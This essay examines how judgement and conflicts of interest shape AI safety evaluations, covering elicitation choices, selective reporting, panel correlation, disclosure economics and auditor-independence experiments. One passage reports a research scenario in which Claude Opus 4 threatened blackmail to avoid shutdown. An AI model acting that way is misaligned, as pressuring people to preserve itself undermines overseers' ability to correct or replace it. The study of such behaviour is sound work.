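# Evaluations that depend on human judgement or on the evaluated party's own staff

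## Where human judgement and interest enter an evaluation

An evaluation of an AI model is a test, or a collection of tests and expert opinions, from which somebody draws a conclusion about what the model can do or how safe it is. Some evaluations require no opinion, such as a unit test, a small automatic check that programmers write for a piece of code, which passes or fails regardless of who runs it. Others depend mainly on opinion. In early 2026, Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, asked 16 of its own staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, a question that 16 other people might well have answered differently. According to the nonprofit METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the staff's answers were the company's main ground for concluding that the model could not automate AI research.

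An evaluation is judgement-dependent when its result could differ if another competent person ran, scored or interpreted it. Many of the most important questions in AI safety can only be evaluated this way, because nobody can safely test by trial whether a model would help to start an epidemic. The people who judge also usually have an interest in the outcome. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers, the companies that build the models, largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. Outside evaluators, the people or organisations that assess a developer's models but are not on its staff, typically come in only when the developer agrees to the work or commissions it.

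The public learns of the results mainly through two kinds of document. A system card (some developers call it a "model card") comes out with a new model and describes the developer's safety tests of it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) says that publishing one builds trust and lets outsiders scrutinise the methods. A risk report covers a period instead of a single release, and in it the developer argues for a conclusion about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, is 186 pages long, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

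### From the question to the published verdict

A developer that tests whether its new model would let an unskilled person carry out a serious cyberattack has already chosen that question over others. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's rule of thumb for such choices, which is to prioritise the risks with the greatest potential for harm and the systems likely to match or beat the current best. The paper acknowledges that this rule could miss other dangerous systems. Testers also choose which attacker to imagine. They should write prompts as clumsy as a beginner's if the worry is a beginner, but they have to push the model much harder if the worry is a state's hacking unit. The same model may look harmless or alarming depending on which attacker they choose.

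Judgement enters next in the choice of tasks. Testers won't attack a real power grid, so they build substitutes, such as a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model has to find a string hidden in a target computer system. The AI Security Institute found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber work, so a poor score in one area is little evidence of how a model would do in the others, and the choice of areas partly determines the result.

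Testers must also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model to do its best. They can use better prompts, tools, extra training, more computing power, or scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it use other programs and try again after a mistake. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of how much elicitation can change a result. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer-overflow flaws, a common kind of memory bug. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could make several. The rise from 71% to 100% partly reflects a decision about what counts as success, since a real attacker can usually try more than once. Elicitation can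 also inflate a score if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later mark, so the AI Security Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. It does not claim that its own elicitation comes close to the most a determined attacker could achieve.

Scoring is easy when the model either finds the flag or does not, but a written plan of attack needs a grader. The Institute has experts write a marking scheme, uses a language model to apply it, and calibrates that model's marks against those of human experts. A person still has to decide whether a break-in that stalls halfway earns half the points or none.

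After scoring, somebody decides which runs count. Suppose that in 100 runs the model succeeds 12 times, fails 38 times and refuses to try 30 times, and the test software crashes in the remaining 20. The success rate is 12% of all runs. It is 15% if the tester drops the crashes, and 24% if the tester also drops the refusals, reasoning that an attacker would find a way round them. A competent person could defend any of the three figures. Real cases can depend on a single data point. For example, METR objected that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey treated one missing answer as a "no".

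Evaluators then compare the number with a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer has said it will take further safety measures. If the threshold in the example were success in one run out of five, the model would stay below it on two of the three counts and cross it on the third. The AI Security Institute would like evaluators to define beforehand which results lie above a threshold, but presents this as a goal, not something it can already do. A finding that a model has not reached a threshold, called a rule-out, depends more on judgement than the opposite finding. Success at a task shows that the model can do it, while failure shows only that these testers, with this much effort, did not get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no principled method exists for telling whether more effort would have changed the outcome. They allow an exception in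 principle for misuse by people, where evaluators need only find everything an attacker could find, so a sound rule-out for the unskilled hacker is at least conceivable. They see no such limit to what testers would have to discover for a model acting on its own.

Evaluations also depend more on judgement as models improve. According to a passage of the Opus 4.6 system card reproduced in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), the model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, so those tests could no longer help to rule anything out. Once a model scores near the maximum, evaluators are left with opinions about whether the tests were hard enough to matter. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of developers' reports from June 2025, complains that companies publish results that often look strong but usually do not explain why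 such results indicate safety.

Wording the conclusion also takes judgement. Anthropic grades risks with phrases such as "very low" and "low", which cannot be calculated from test scores. In the August 2026 report, the grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings (the danger that a model works against its users' intentions where much is at stake) rose from "very low" to "low". The grade for automated research stayed at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* interprets it as held with noticeably less conviction than before, so the same word covered two different states of belief. A 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues more broadly that assessments of models' intentions are less reliable than system cards and risk reports make them appear.

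The last step is publication, when a person decides which of these numbers and sentences outsiders will read. Sometimes that person works for the developer even when the evaluator does not. For example, Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give in a November 2026 report on the company's pace of development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

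### Discretion and interest

Discretion is an evaluator's freedom to choose among defensible ways of testing, scoring or interpreting, so it covers dropping the crashed runs in the example but not writing down 5% when the count came to 12%.

An evaluator has an interest when they gain or lose by the result, whether through pay, equity, career, access to models or conviction. Having an interest does not imply wrongdoing, since even a scrupulous person with shares in a company has an interest in its success. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many of the people who understand the most advanced models hold equity in the firms that build them. An evaluator's interest in the result varies independently of how much discretion they have.

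| | Evaluator gains or loses little by the result | Evaluator gains or loses much by the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Little discretion** | A university group without industry money reruns a published set of unit tests on a released model. | A developer reports its new model's score on a public multiple-choice test, using the prompt and the number of attempts that the test's makers prescribe. |
| **Much discretion** | A biologist on a flat government fee spends two days questioning a model and then writes down how far it would help a beginner. | A developer's employees, who own shares in it, judge whether its model could replace a junior colleague. |

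The developer with the multiple-choice test wants a high score, but it can do little to get one short of cheating, and anybody with access to the model can repeat the run. The biologist could easily be wrong but has no particular reason to err in one direction. The employees also rely on judgement, and they have a reason to favour one result. They can resolve each doubtful point in the way that suits them without breaking a rule or lying, and a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether they did.

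Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. A public benchmark leaves some choice of settings to whoever runs it, unless its makers have fixed them all. An evaluator with no money at stake may still have a stake in the result after spending ten years arguing in print that models are dangerous, or that they are not.

### Noise, bias, selective reporting and fraud

A wrong result can come about in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

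Competent assessors disagree partly at random. The Memo quotes figures from the Opus 4.6 system card in which estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. Some of that spread is presumably real, since people do different jobs, but a range that wide also suggests that respondents understood the question differently. Clearer questions help, and so does averaging over more assessors. If each assessor's estimate is the true value plus a shared bias *b* and a random error with standard deviation σ, averaging over *n* independent assessors reduces the standard deviation of the random error to σ/√*n*, so sixteen assessors cut it to a quarter. Adding assessors does not reduce *b*.

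Assessors who would all prefer the same answer can unconsciously drift towards it, and adding more such assessors makes the result more precise without removing their shared bias. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, an Asterisk article on how developers present their models, says that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate, because it can be difficult to know how good a model is. The remedies are to find assessors who do not share the preference, or to blind the available ones by withholding facts that could sway them, such as whose model produced an answer.

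Even when every score is honest, blinding does not stop someone from publishing only the favourable ones. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, warn that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead if it is reported selectively. The defence is to commit to a plan beforehand, which scientists call preregistration. Before it starts work on a new model, the AI Security Institute writes down its methods, its scoring protocol and the kind of headline claims it expects. It leaves the final prompts and settings out of the plan because testers can only work those out once they have the model. So preregistration, at least as the Institute practises it, limits the choice of what to report much more than the choice of how much effort to put into testing.

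Fraud means knowingly inventing or altering a result. Preregistration and blinded assessors do not prevent it, because a fraudster can fill in the preregistration form and change the assessors' scores afterwards. Fraud is harder when someone else holds the raw records, a second party can rerun the test, and there is a penalty. The distinction between fraud and bias also affects how developers and critics should treat each other. A developer that treats every question about bias as an accusation of fraud will not fix the bias, and a critic who alleges fraud without evidence gives the developer an excuse not to.

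### Who gains from which verdict

Developers do not always have an interest in a verdict of "safe", so readers cannot discount every verdict by the same amount. A developer has a reason to want a low score because it must take safety measures, which may take money and time, if its model crosses a capability threshold. But it also has a reason to want a high score, because it sells its models on their ability. Asterisk gives the example of PaLM, a large language model from Google. The press release would have led a trusting reader to rank PaLM above the earlier GPT-3.5, but the general view later was that PaLM was worse for most uses, largely because it gained little from being prompted to work through intermediate steps, a technique that improves most models.

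Both motives can apply to the same number. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Scripps News reported that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. An investor may welcome that figure and a regulator may not. The episode doesn't show which audience Anthropic had in mind, if either, and an outsider can't tell the direction of the bias from the company's incentives alone.

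Researchers may also benefit from alarming results. In 2025 Anthropic staff built a scenario in which a model learned that the person planning to shut it down was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that it is easy to steer a model towards a headline. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, did not deny the steering, and told Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the aim was to "purposely create a demo which is as shockingly harmful as possible" to show people what the risk looks like. The two men are partly arguing about different claims. A determined search for one instance is the right way to show that a model *can* behave this way, and is a form of elicitation. But it is nearly worthless as evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use, and much of the press coverage did not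 distinguish between the two claims.

Outside evaluators also have interests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an organisation that relies on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to please them. METR relies on donations instead. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no gifts from employees of the leading ones, though it makes heavy use of free tokens, the units in which developers meter access to their models. This makes METR dependent on its donors. Its *Updates* page lists about $71 million of commitments in the six months to August 2026, and its mission statement starts from the possibility that humanity loses control of AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists a single gift of $22.7 million from the funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Donors who give because they fear a catastrophe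 might become less willing to give after a long run of reassuring findings, and the evaluators' staff may share that fear.

That is a conjecture about motives, and at least one case counts against the crude version, in which an evaluator simply wants to cause alarm. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, even though it judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

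### Five questions to ask of any evaluator

Readers can't know what an evaluator was thinking, so they do better to ask about the arrangements the evaluator worked under. Published reports describe these less fully than they should. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they described such arrangements, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a comprehensive account. Only three reports gave any information on how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and only seven on their access and resources. None scored a 2 on either point. The scores are themselves human judgements, and they measure how open the reports are rather than how good the testing was.

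1. Who chose it? A developer that picks its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, or an excellent one whose speciality lies well away from the model's weak spots.

2. Who pays it? The answer should include payment in kind. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts free credits for using models from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

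3. What may it see? Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. The AI Security Institute considers it important to have a version of the model without safety training, the power to switch safeguards off, and the means to train the model further. An evaluator without these can still find dangers, but its rule-outs deserve less weight.

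4. Who controls what it publishes? The answer can differ between two evaluators of one company. Under the terms that UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* described in October 2026, the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, whereas METR does not, and Anthropic may ask METR only for removals in narrow categories.

5. Who checks its work? METR has reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, so readers of those sections have a second opinion. METR's own estimate of Anthropic's pace is harder to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions on the ground that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and in the same statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed, he accepted that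 they make METR's work harder for others to verify.

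## What theory says about results from interested evaluators

Readers who know who chose an evaluator, who paid it and who edited its report still have to decide how far to discount its verdict. They could calculate this exactly with probability theory if they knew how often the evaluator passes safe models and how often it passes dangerous ones. Nobody knows those rates for real AI evaluations, so the example here uses invented ones.

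### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose that 30% of models are dangerous. A disinterested evaluator passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the dangerous ones. An interested evaluator, who settles doubtful points in favour of a pass, passes 99% of the safe models and 70% of the dangerous ones.

| Evaluator | Passes among 700 safe models | Passes among 300 dangerous models | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
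|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 665 | 60 | 60 / 725 = 8% | 240 / 275 = 87% |
| Interested | 693 | 210 | 210 / 903 = 23% | 90 / 97 = 93% |

Someone who mistakes the interested evaluator for a disinterested one will estimate the probability of danger after a pass at 8%, when it is 23%. Someone who thinks the two kinds of evaluator are equally likely should estimate it at about 17%.

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply with odds. The odds of danger start at 3 to 7. A pass multiplies them by the rate at which the evaluator passes dangerous models, divided by the rate at which it passes safe ones. That factor is 20/95, or 0.21, for the disinterested evaluator and 70/99, or 0.71, for the interested one, so the interested evaluator's pass is weak evidence of safety. Four such passes would bring the probability of danger down to 10% and five to 7%, roughly what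 one disinterested pass achieves, but only if the interested evaluators erred independently of each other, which they seldom would.

In the example, a fail from the interested evaluator is stronger evidence of danger than a fail from the disinterested one. It puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 93%, compared with 87%. This matches the familiar idea that an admission against interest deserves belief, which holds only when the evaluator's interest reduces false alarms by a larger factor than true ones. Here, false alarms drop from 5% of safe models to 1%, a factor of five, while true alarms drop from 80% of dangerous models to 30%, a factor of less than three. If the interested evaluator passed only 97% of the safe models, its fail would put the probability of danger at 81%, and the disinterested evaluator's fail would be stronger evidence.

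How strongly a fail from an interested evaluator indicates danger depends on how the interest affects the results. If the evaluator tests honestly and then talks itself out of borderline fails, it will mostly discard false alarms, provided false alarms tend to be borderline, and the remaining fails will be stronger evidence. If it overturns fails at random, the remaining ones will be exactly as strong as before. If the pressure to pass is greatest for the most capable models, because those earn the most, the evaluator might suppress mainly true alarms, which would make the remaining fails weaker evidence. Even in the first case, the stronger fails don't make up for the dangerous models that are missed, since the interested evaluator catches 90 of 300 and the disinterested one catches 240.

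By the same reasoning, reassurance from an evaluator who gains from alarm can be stronger evidence than reassurance from a neutral one. If METR's donors and staff lean towards alarm, its agreement that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research should persuade a reader more than Anthropic's own statement of that conclusion.

A reader who knows exactly how a test is biased can correct for the bias in what they believe, but can't recover information that the test never collected. Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the chance of danger is at most 10%, and the developer may design the test. The developer could choose one that passes all 700 safe models and 77 of the 300 dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 9.9% chance of being dangerous (77 in 777), so the regulator, who understands the design and makes no mistake, approves all 777. A perfect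 test would have stopped the 77 dangerous models.

### Picking the best of several honest results

An evaluator can produce a misleading number without shading any judgement. Suppose a developer can run a benchmark with five set-ups that differ in prompt or tools, and nobody can say which is right. Each gives an honest score, and the scores follow a bell curve around the model's average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer that reports its best set-up gains about 3.5 points on average. Its statement that "with this prompt, the model scored 63.5" can be true of a model that averages 60. The gain would be 1.7 points with two set-ups, 4.6 with ten and 5.6 with twenty, so most of it comes from the first few.

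A developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous ability can do the reverse and report the lowest of several results. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the model averages 62, so it should count as having crossed. A single set-up chosen in advance would score below 60 about 25% of the time. The lowest of five would do so 77% of the time, and the average of all five only 7% of the time.

Reporting the highest score is sometimes right. When an evaluation is meant to rule out a dangerous capability, the top score is closer to what matters than the average, because somebody who wants to misuse the model will also keep the prompt that works best. But part of a top score is luck, and rerunning the winning set-up on fresh tasks shows how much, because only the part due to luck disappears.

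Readers can subtract the 3.5 points themselves only if they know that the developer tried five set-ups. The developer may not have kept count, since a team that keeps adjusting its set-up after disappointing scores and stops at a pleasing one makes the same selection without deciding to.

### Why sixteen assessors may count as three

Averaging cuts random error by √*n* only if the *n* assessors are independent, and colleagues rarely are. They use the same model with the same tools and discuss it over lunch. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two assessors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. If each assessor's error has variance σ², the variance of the average is

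σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] / *n*

and the panel is worth as much as this number of independent assessors:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

For 16 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is 16 / 5.5, or about 3. Adding people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which here is 3.3. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has published the correlation for the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey. But it would be strange to assume a correlation of zero for people who work at the same company.

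The formula covers errors that could have gone either way. The shared bias *b* comes on top of it, so that the average squared error of the panel is

*b*² + σ² × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*]

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. Suppose employees estimate what percentage of a junior researcher's tasks a model can do. Each has a random error of 20 points, the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and all of them lean 10 points too low. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is 22 points for one employee, 15.4 for sixteen and 14.8 for a thousand. Four outsiders with the same random error, no shared lean and a correlation of 0.1 would have a typical error of 11.4 points, which is lower than that of the thousand employees.

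The employees' answers would not show this, because shared errors do not make people disagree. A standard error computed from the spread of the sixteen answers would be about 4 points, although the typical error is actually 15. Close agreement within a panel that shares an interest is therefore poor evidence that the panel is right.

### When silence counts as bad news

So far the reader has had to rely on whatever the interested party chose to report. Economists have a well-known argument that this need not matter, because under certain conditions the party will voluntarily report everything it knows.

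Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and may say as much or as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with his words, the seller does best by stating the true number.

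The argument doesn't need competition or a seller with a reputation to protect. Grossman chose a seller who will never meet the buyer again, because such a seller has the strongest motive to mislead. He concludes that a law against lying is enough, and that a law that also compels disclosure adds nothing where checking is free. A reader who accepted this argument would take "the model stayed below the threshold" to mean that it stayed barely below.

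Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, and is more explicit that buyers must be able to detect when the salesman is holding something back. In effect, they can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom calls an extreme form of the assumption. He also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* facts out of a larger number. The salesman then reports the *k* most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. By that logic, if a launch announcement gives five benchmark scores out of forty, the reader should assume, at least if the tests are comparable, that the model did no better on the other thirty-five than on the weakest of the five.

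AI evaluation fails to meet several of these conditions. The first is that outsiders can check the claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A score on a public benchmark can be checked like the diamond's weight, but "the risk is very low" is like the doctor's claim, and the argument gives no reason to expect such statements to be true.

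In Grossman's account, a seller whose claims can't be verified can offer a warranty instead. A lawyer, for example, can offer to charge $10,000 if she wins and $1,000 if she loses, and a client can take a refusal of such terms as a sign of low skill. A warranty works only if both sides can observe the outcome and the seller can pay. It might work for a model that leaks customers' data, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody alive to claim payment.

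The seller must also know the quality of what he sells, and buyers must know that he knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and keeps quiet about low quality, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller found low quality or got no result. Suppose again that the chance of danger is 30%, and that a developer's private tests are always right when they give an answer. If they always give one, silence means certain danger. If they fail to give one in a fifth of cases, silence means a 68% chance of danger, and if they fail in half of them, 46%. So the more often tests of AI models are inconclusive, the less suspicion a developer raises by withholding a bad result.

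Disclosure can also take staff time or expose commercial secrets. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is a burden, each party may reveal less because it expects the others to reveal more. The person who relies on them can then be worse informed with more informants. When concealing or falsifying information is the burden instead, candour by one party encourages candour in the others. This is a reason to penalise omissions before adding more evaluators.

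Finally, the argument requires readers to assume the worst about anything a report omits. Few of the reports that Staufer and colleagues scored disclosed how the evaluators were chosen or paid. If the argument applied in full, the organisations behind the other reports would have disclosed this too, to avoid the worst interpretation. Either their readers did not assume the worst, or the omission looked innocent because almost every organisation made it. A standard list of items that every report must address would help with the second problem, because readers notice a blank entry more easily than a missing sentence.

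### Shopping among honest raters

A client can also choose among evaluators instead of among results. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a company that wants to sell an asset, such as a bundle of loans, and gets ratings from several agencies. The company sees the ratings before the public does and publishes the most favourable. Every agency in the model is honest, and its estimates are right on average. The published ratings are still too high, for the same reason that the best result from five set-ups is too high. Investors who take them at face value pay too much.

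In the model, this problem is worse for assets that are harder to rate. Two competent agencies will rate a simple asset almost identically, so a second rating is hardly worth the fee. Their ratings of a complicated asset differ more, and the client's gain from choosing the higher one grows in proportion. With two raters, the higher rating is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, which is about half a point if the standard deviation is 1 point and 3.4 points if it is 6. Inflation can therefore rise because assets become harder to judge, even if everyone is as honest as before. More competition among the agencies also increases inflation, since it gives the client more ratings to choose from.

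The analogy with AI is fairly close. Evaluators increasingly depend on opinions, which vary more than test scores do, so developers would have more to gain from choosing among outside evaluators as that market grows. The analogy is weaker where evaluators publish without the developer's permission, because the developer can't suppress a rating it dislikes.

Requiring clients to publish every rating they commission would stop the shopping in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. But a client could still learn which evaluators tend to be lenient and commission only those, leaving no unfavourable rating to publish. To prevent this, someone other than the client has to choose the evaluator.

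### How honest people drift

None of these models explains what happens in the mind of an evaluator who sincerely tries to get the answer right. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Kunda (1990) reviewed the evidence on this and proposed that people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, and accept it only if they find enough. But their wish biases this search without their noticing, so the result seems objective to them.

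One study in Kunda's review gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while men's consumption made no difference. The result for men suggests that the women weren't just relying on other reasons to think caffeine harmless, since men who drank a lot of coffee would presumably have had the same reasons. In another study, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime, and criticised the methods of whichever one contradicted their view. Their criticisms, such as that the sample was too small, were reasonable, but they applied them unevenly.

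Wanting a particular result has a limited effect on judgement. In a related caffeine experiment, readers with a reason to reject a study still recognised which parts of its method were strong, though they rated those parts lower than other readers did. So the bias should be larger when the evidence is more ambiguous. An employee who hopes that a model is harmless can't deny that it broke into the target when it plainly did, but if it broke into the first of two machines and then stalled, she can find several sensible reasons to call that a fail.

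Kunda also suggests that wanting a particular conclusion may only affect which question people ask. People tend to test an idea by looking for cases that fit it. In one study, participants read about a woman and later judged whether she suited a certain job. They recalled more of her outgoing behaviour if the job called for an extravert, and more of her introverted behaviour if it called for an introvert. If this is right, a team that asks "can we show that this model is safe?" and a team that asks "can we show that it is dangerous?" may reach different conclusions from the same logs, whoever pays them.

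Many of the studies can also be explained by what people already believed, and she wrote that the case for a biased search of memory was "by no means ironclad". The evidence that wishes influence conclusions was stronger than the evidence about how they do it.

Max Bazerman and several co-authors applied this psychology to auditors, the accountants who check a company's books. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, 1997) begins with the drugstore chain Phar-Mor, whose auditors failed to detect that it was inflating its inventory. Bazerman and his co-authors argue that even an honest auditor finds it psychologically impossible to be impartial when the company's management hires and pays the auditor. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the process "moral seduction" because professionals often do not realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised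 them.

"Impossible" is too strong a word on Kunda's account, because she holds that evidence can make anyone accept an unwelcome conclusion. The claim is most plausible for questions on which two careful auditors could disagree. Accounting has many such questions, and AI evaluation probably has more because it has had far less time to settle its rules.

### Where the theories disagree about remedies

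The theories agree that interested evaluators can mislead without lying, but they give conflicting advice about what to do.

| If the problem is mainly ... | Penalties for false statements | Disclosure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliberate shading | deter, if detection is likely enough | lets readers discount the verdict | removes the motive |
| selection among honest results | do nothing, since no statement is false | works if it covers every run | works if the independent party decides what to publish |
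| silence, where Grossman's conditions hold | suffice | happens without compulsion | is unnecessary |
| shopping among raters | do nothing, since each rater is honest | works if it covers every rating | fails while the client chooses the rater |
| motivated reasoning | do little, since evaluators believe what they report | does little and may backfire | is the main remedy |

The conflict is clearest in the case of penalties. Suppose a calculating evaluator would gain $100,000 by biasing a verdict and would be fined $1 million if caught. If the chance of detection is 5%, she will bias it, because the expected fine is $50,000. At 15%, the expected fine is $150,000 and she no longer gains from doing so. An evaluator who sincerely believes her biased verdict doesn't make this calculation, because she doesn't think she has anything to hide.

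In the studies Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully and showed less of several common biases. The warning that they would have to do so worked only if it came before they saw the evidence. The participants had no reason to prefer one answer, so the studies don't show that the same warning would restrain someone who does. In the research on the death penalty, telling readers to be objective had no effect on their bias, but the bias disappeared when they were asked how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

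The theories also disagree about whether disclosing the interest helps. The Bayesian example implies that a reader who learns of the interest can revise 8% up to 23% only if they also know the pass rates, which no statement of interests contains. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore were more pessimistic about disclosure in a later article on auditors. According to a summary by the accountant James R. Martin, they argued that investors can't accurately allow for a conflict even when they know of it, and that disclosing one could make auditors more biased. They also expected little from stricter accounting standards, because even slight ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement, and they wanted to remove the incentives altogether.

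Independence has a drawback that none of these theoretical models includes, although it looks like the safest remedy in the table. The people with the least stake in a model are often those who know least about it, and a pass from an ignorant evaluator may be worth no more than one from an interested evaluator. An evaluator who passes 90% of safe models and 64% of dangerous ones, only because they can't reliably tell them apart, also leaves a 23% chance that a model that passes is dangerous.

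The choice between penalties and structural change therefore depends on whether evaluators believe their own slanted verdicts. Paying them for accuracy in private, where a favourable answer earns nothing, would help to show whether they do. The slant should disappear if it was deliberate and remain if it came from motivated reasoning. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) ran experiments along these lines in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* and found that the slant remained.

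## Experiments on evaluators who have a stake

Ordinary records rarely show how much an evaluator's stake changes a result. If auditors hired by the companies they audit are more generous than government inspectors, the money may have swayed them, or the companies may have picked auditors who were already generous. An experimenter can separate these explanations by deciding who works for whom. Economists did this with working auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and psychologists have done it with accountants and expert witnesses. Medical researchers have made a similar comparison within clinical trials.

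### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how each plant in the study chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and a fresh certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

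Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken every measurement they reported.

The researchers and the pollution board ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose at random which plants would keep the usual system (240 did) and which would get a new one (233). The new system had four parts:

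1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
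4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the usual system. The auditors there did not know that their readings might be repeated, and the results did not affect anyone's pay, so the comparison shows how auditors reported when they expected no check.

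The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. For suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney gas, auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit, but the repeat readings found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This suggests that many auditors wrote down a safe number instead of measuring, because it was cheaper, even when an accurate reading would have made the client look better.

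Under the usual system, auditors reported that about 84% of readings across all pollutants met the limit, but only about 56% of the repeat readings did. The new system cut this excess of 29 percentage points by 23 points, or about 80%. At least 34% of the readings that auditors called compliant were false under the usual system, compared with at least 8% under the new one. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for particulate matter, while the colleges found 14% there.

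Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year, and nine had done so in the first, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Better auditors volunteering for the new system can't explain this difference, and neither can the extra income, which a firm had whichever plant it was visiting. A stricter comparison of each firm's readings with the colleges' repeat readings points the same way, but it uses far fewer readings and the result could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

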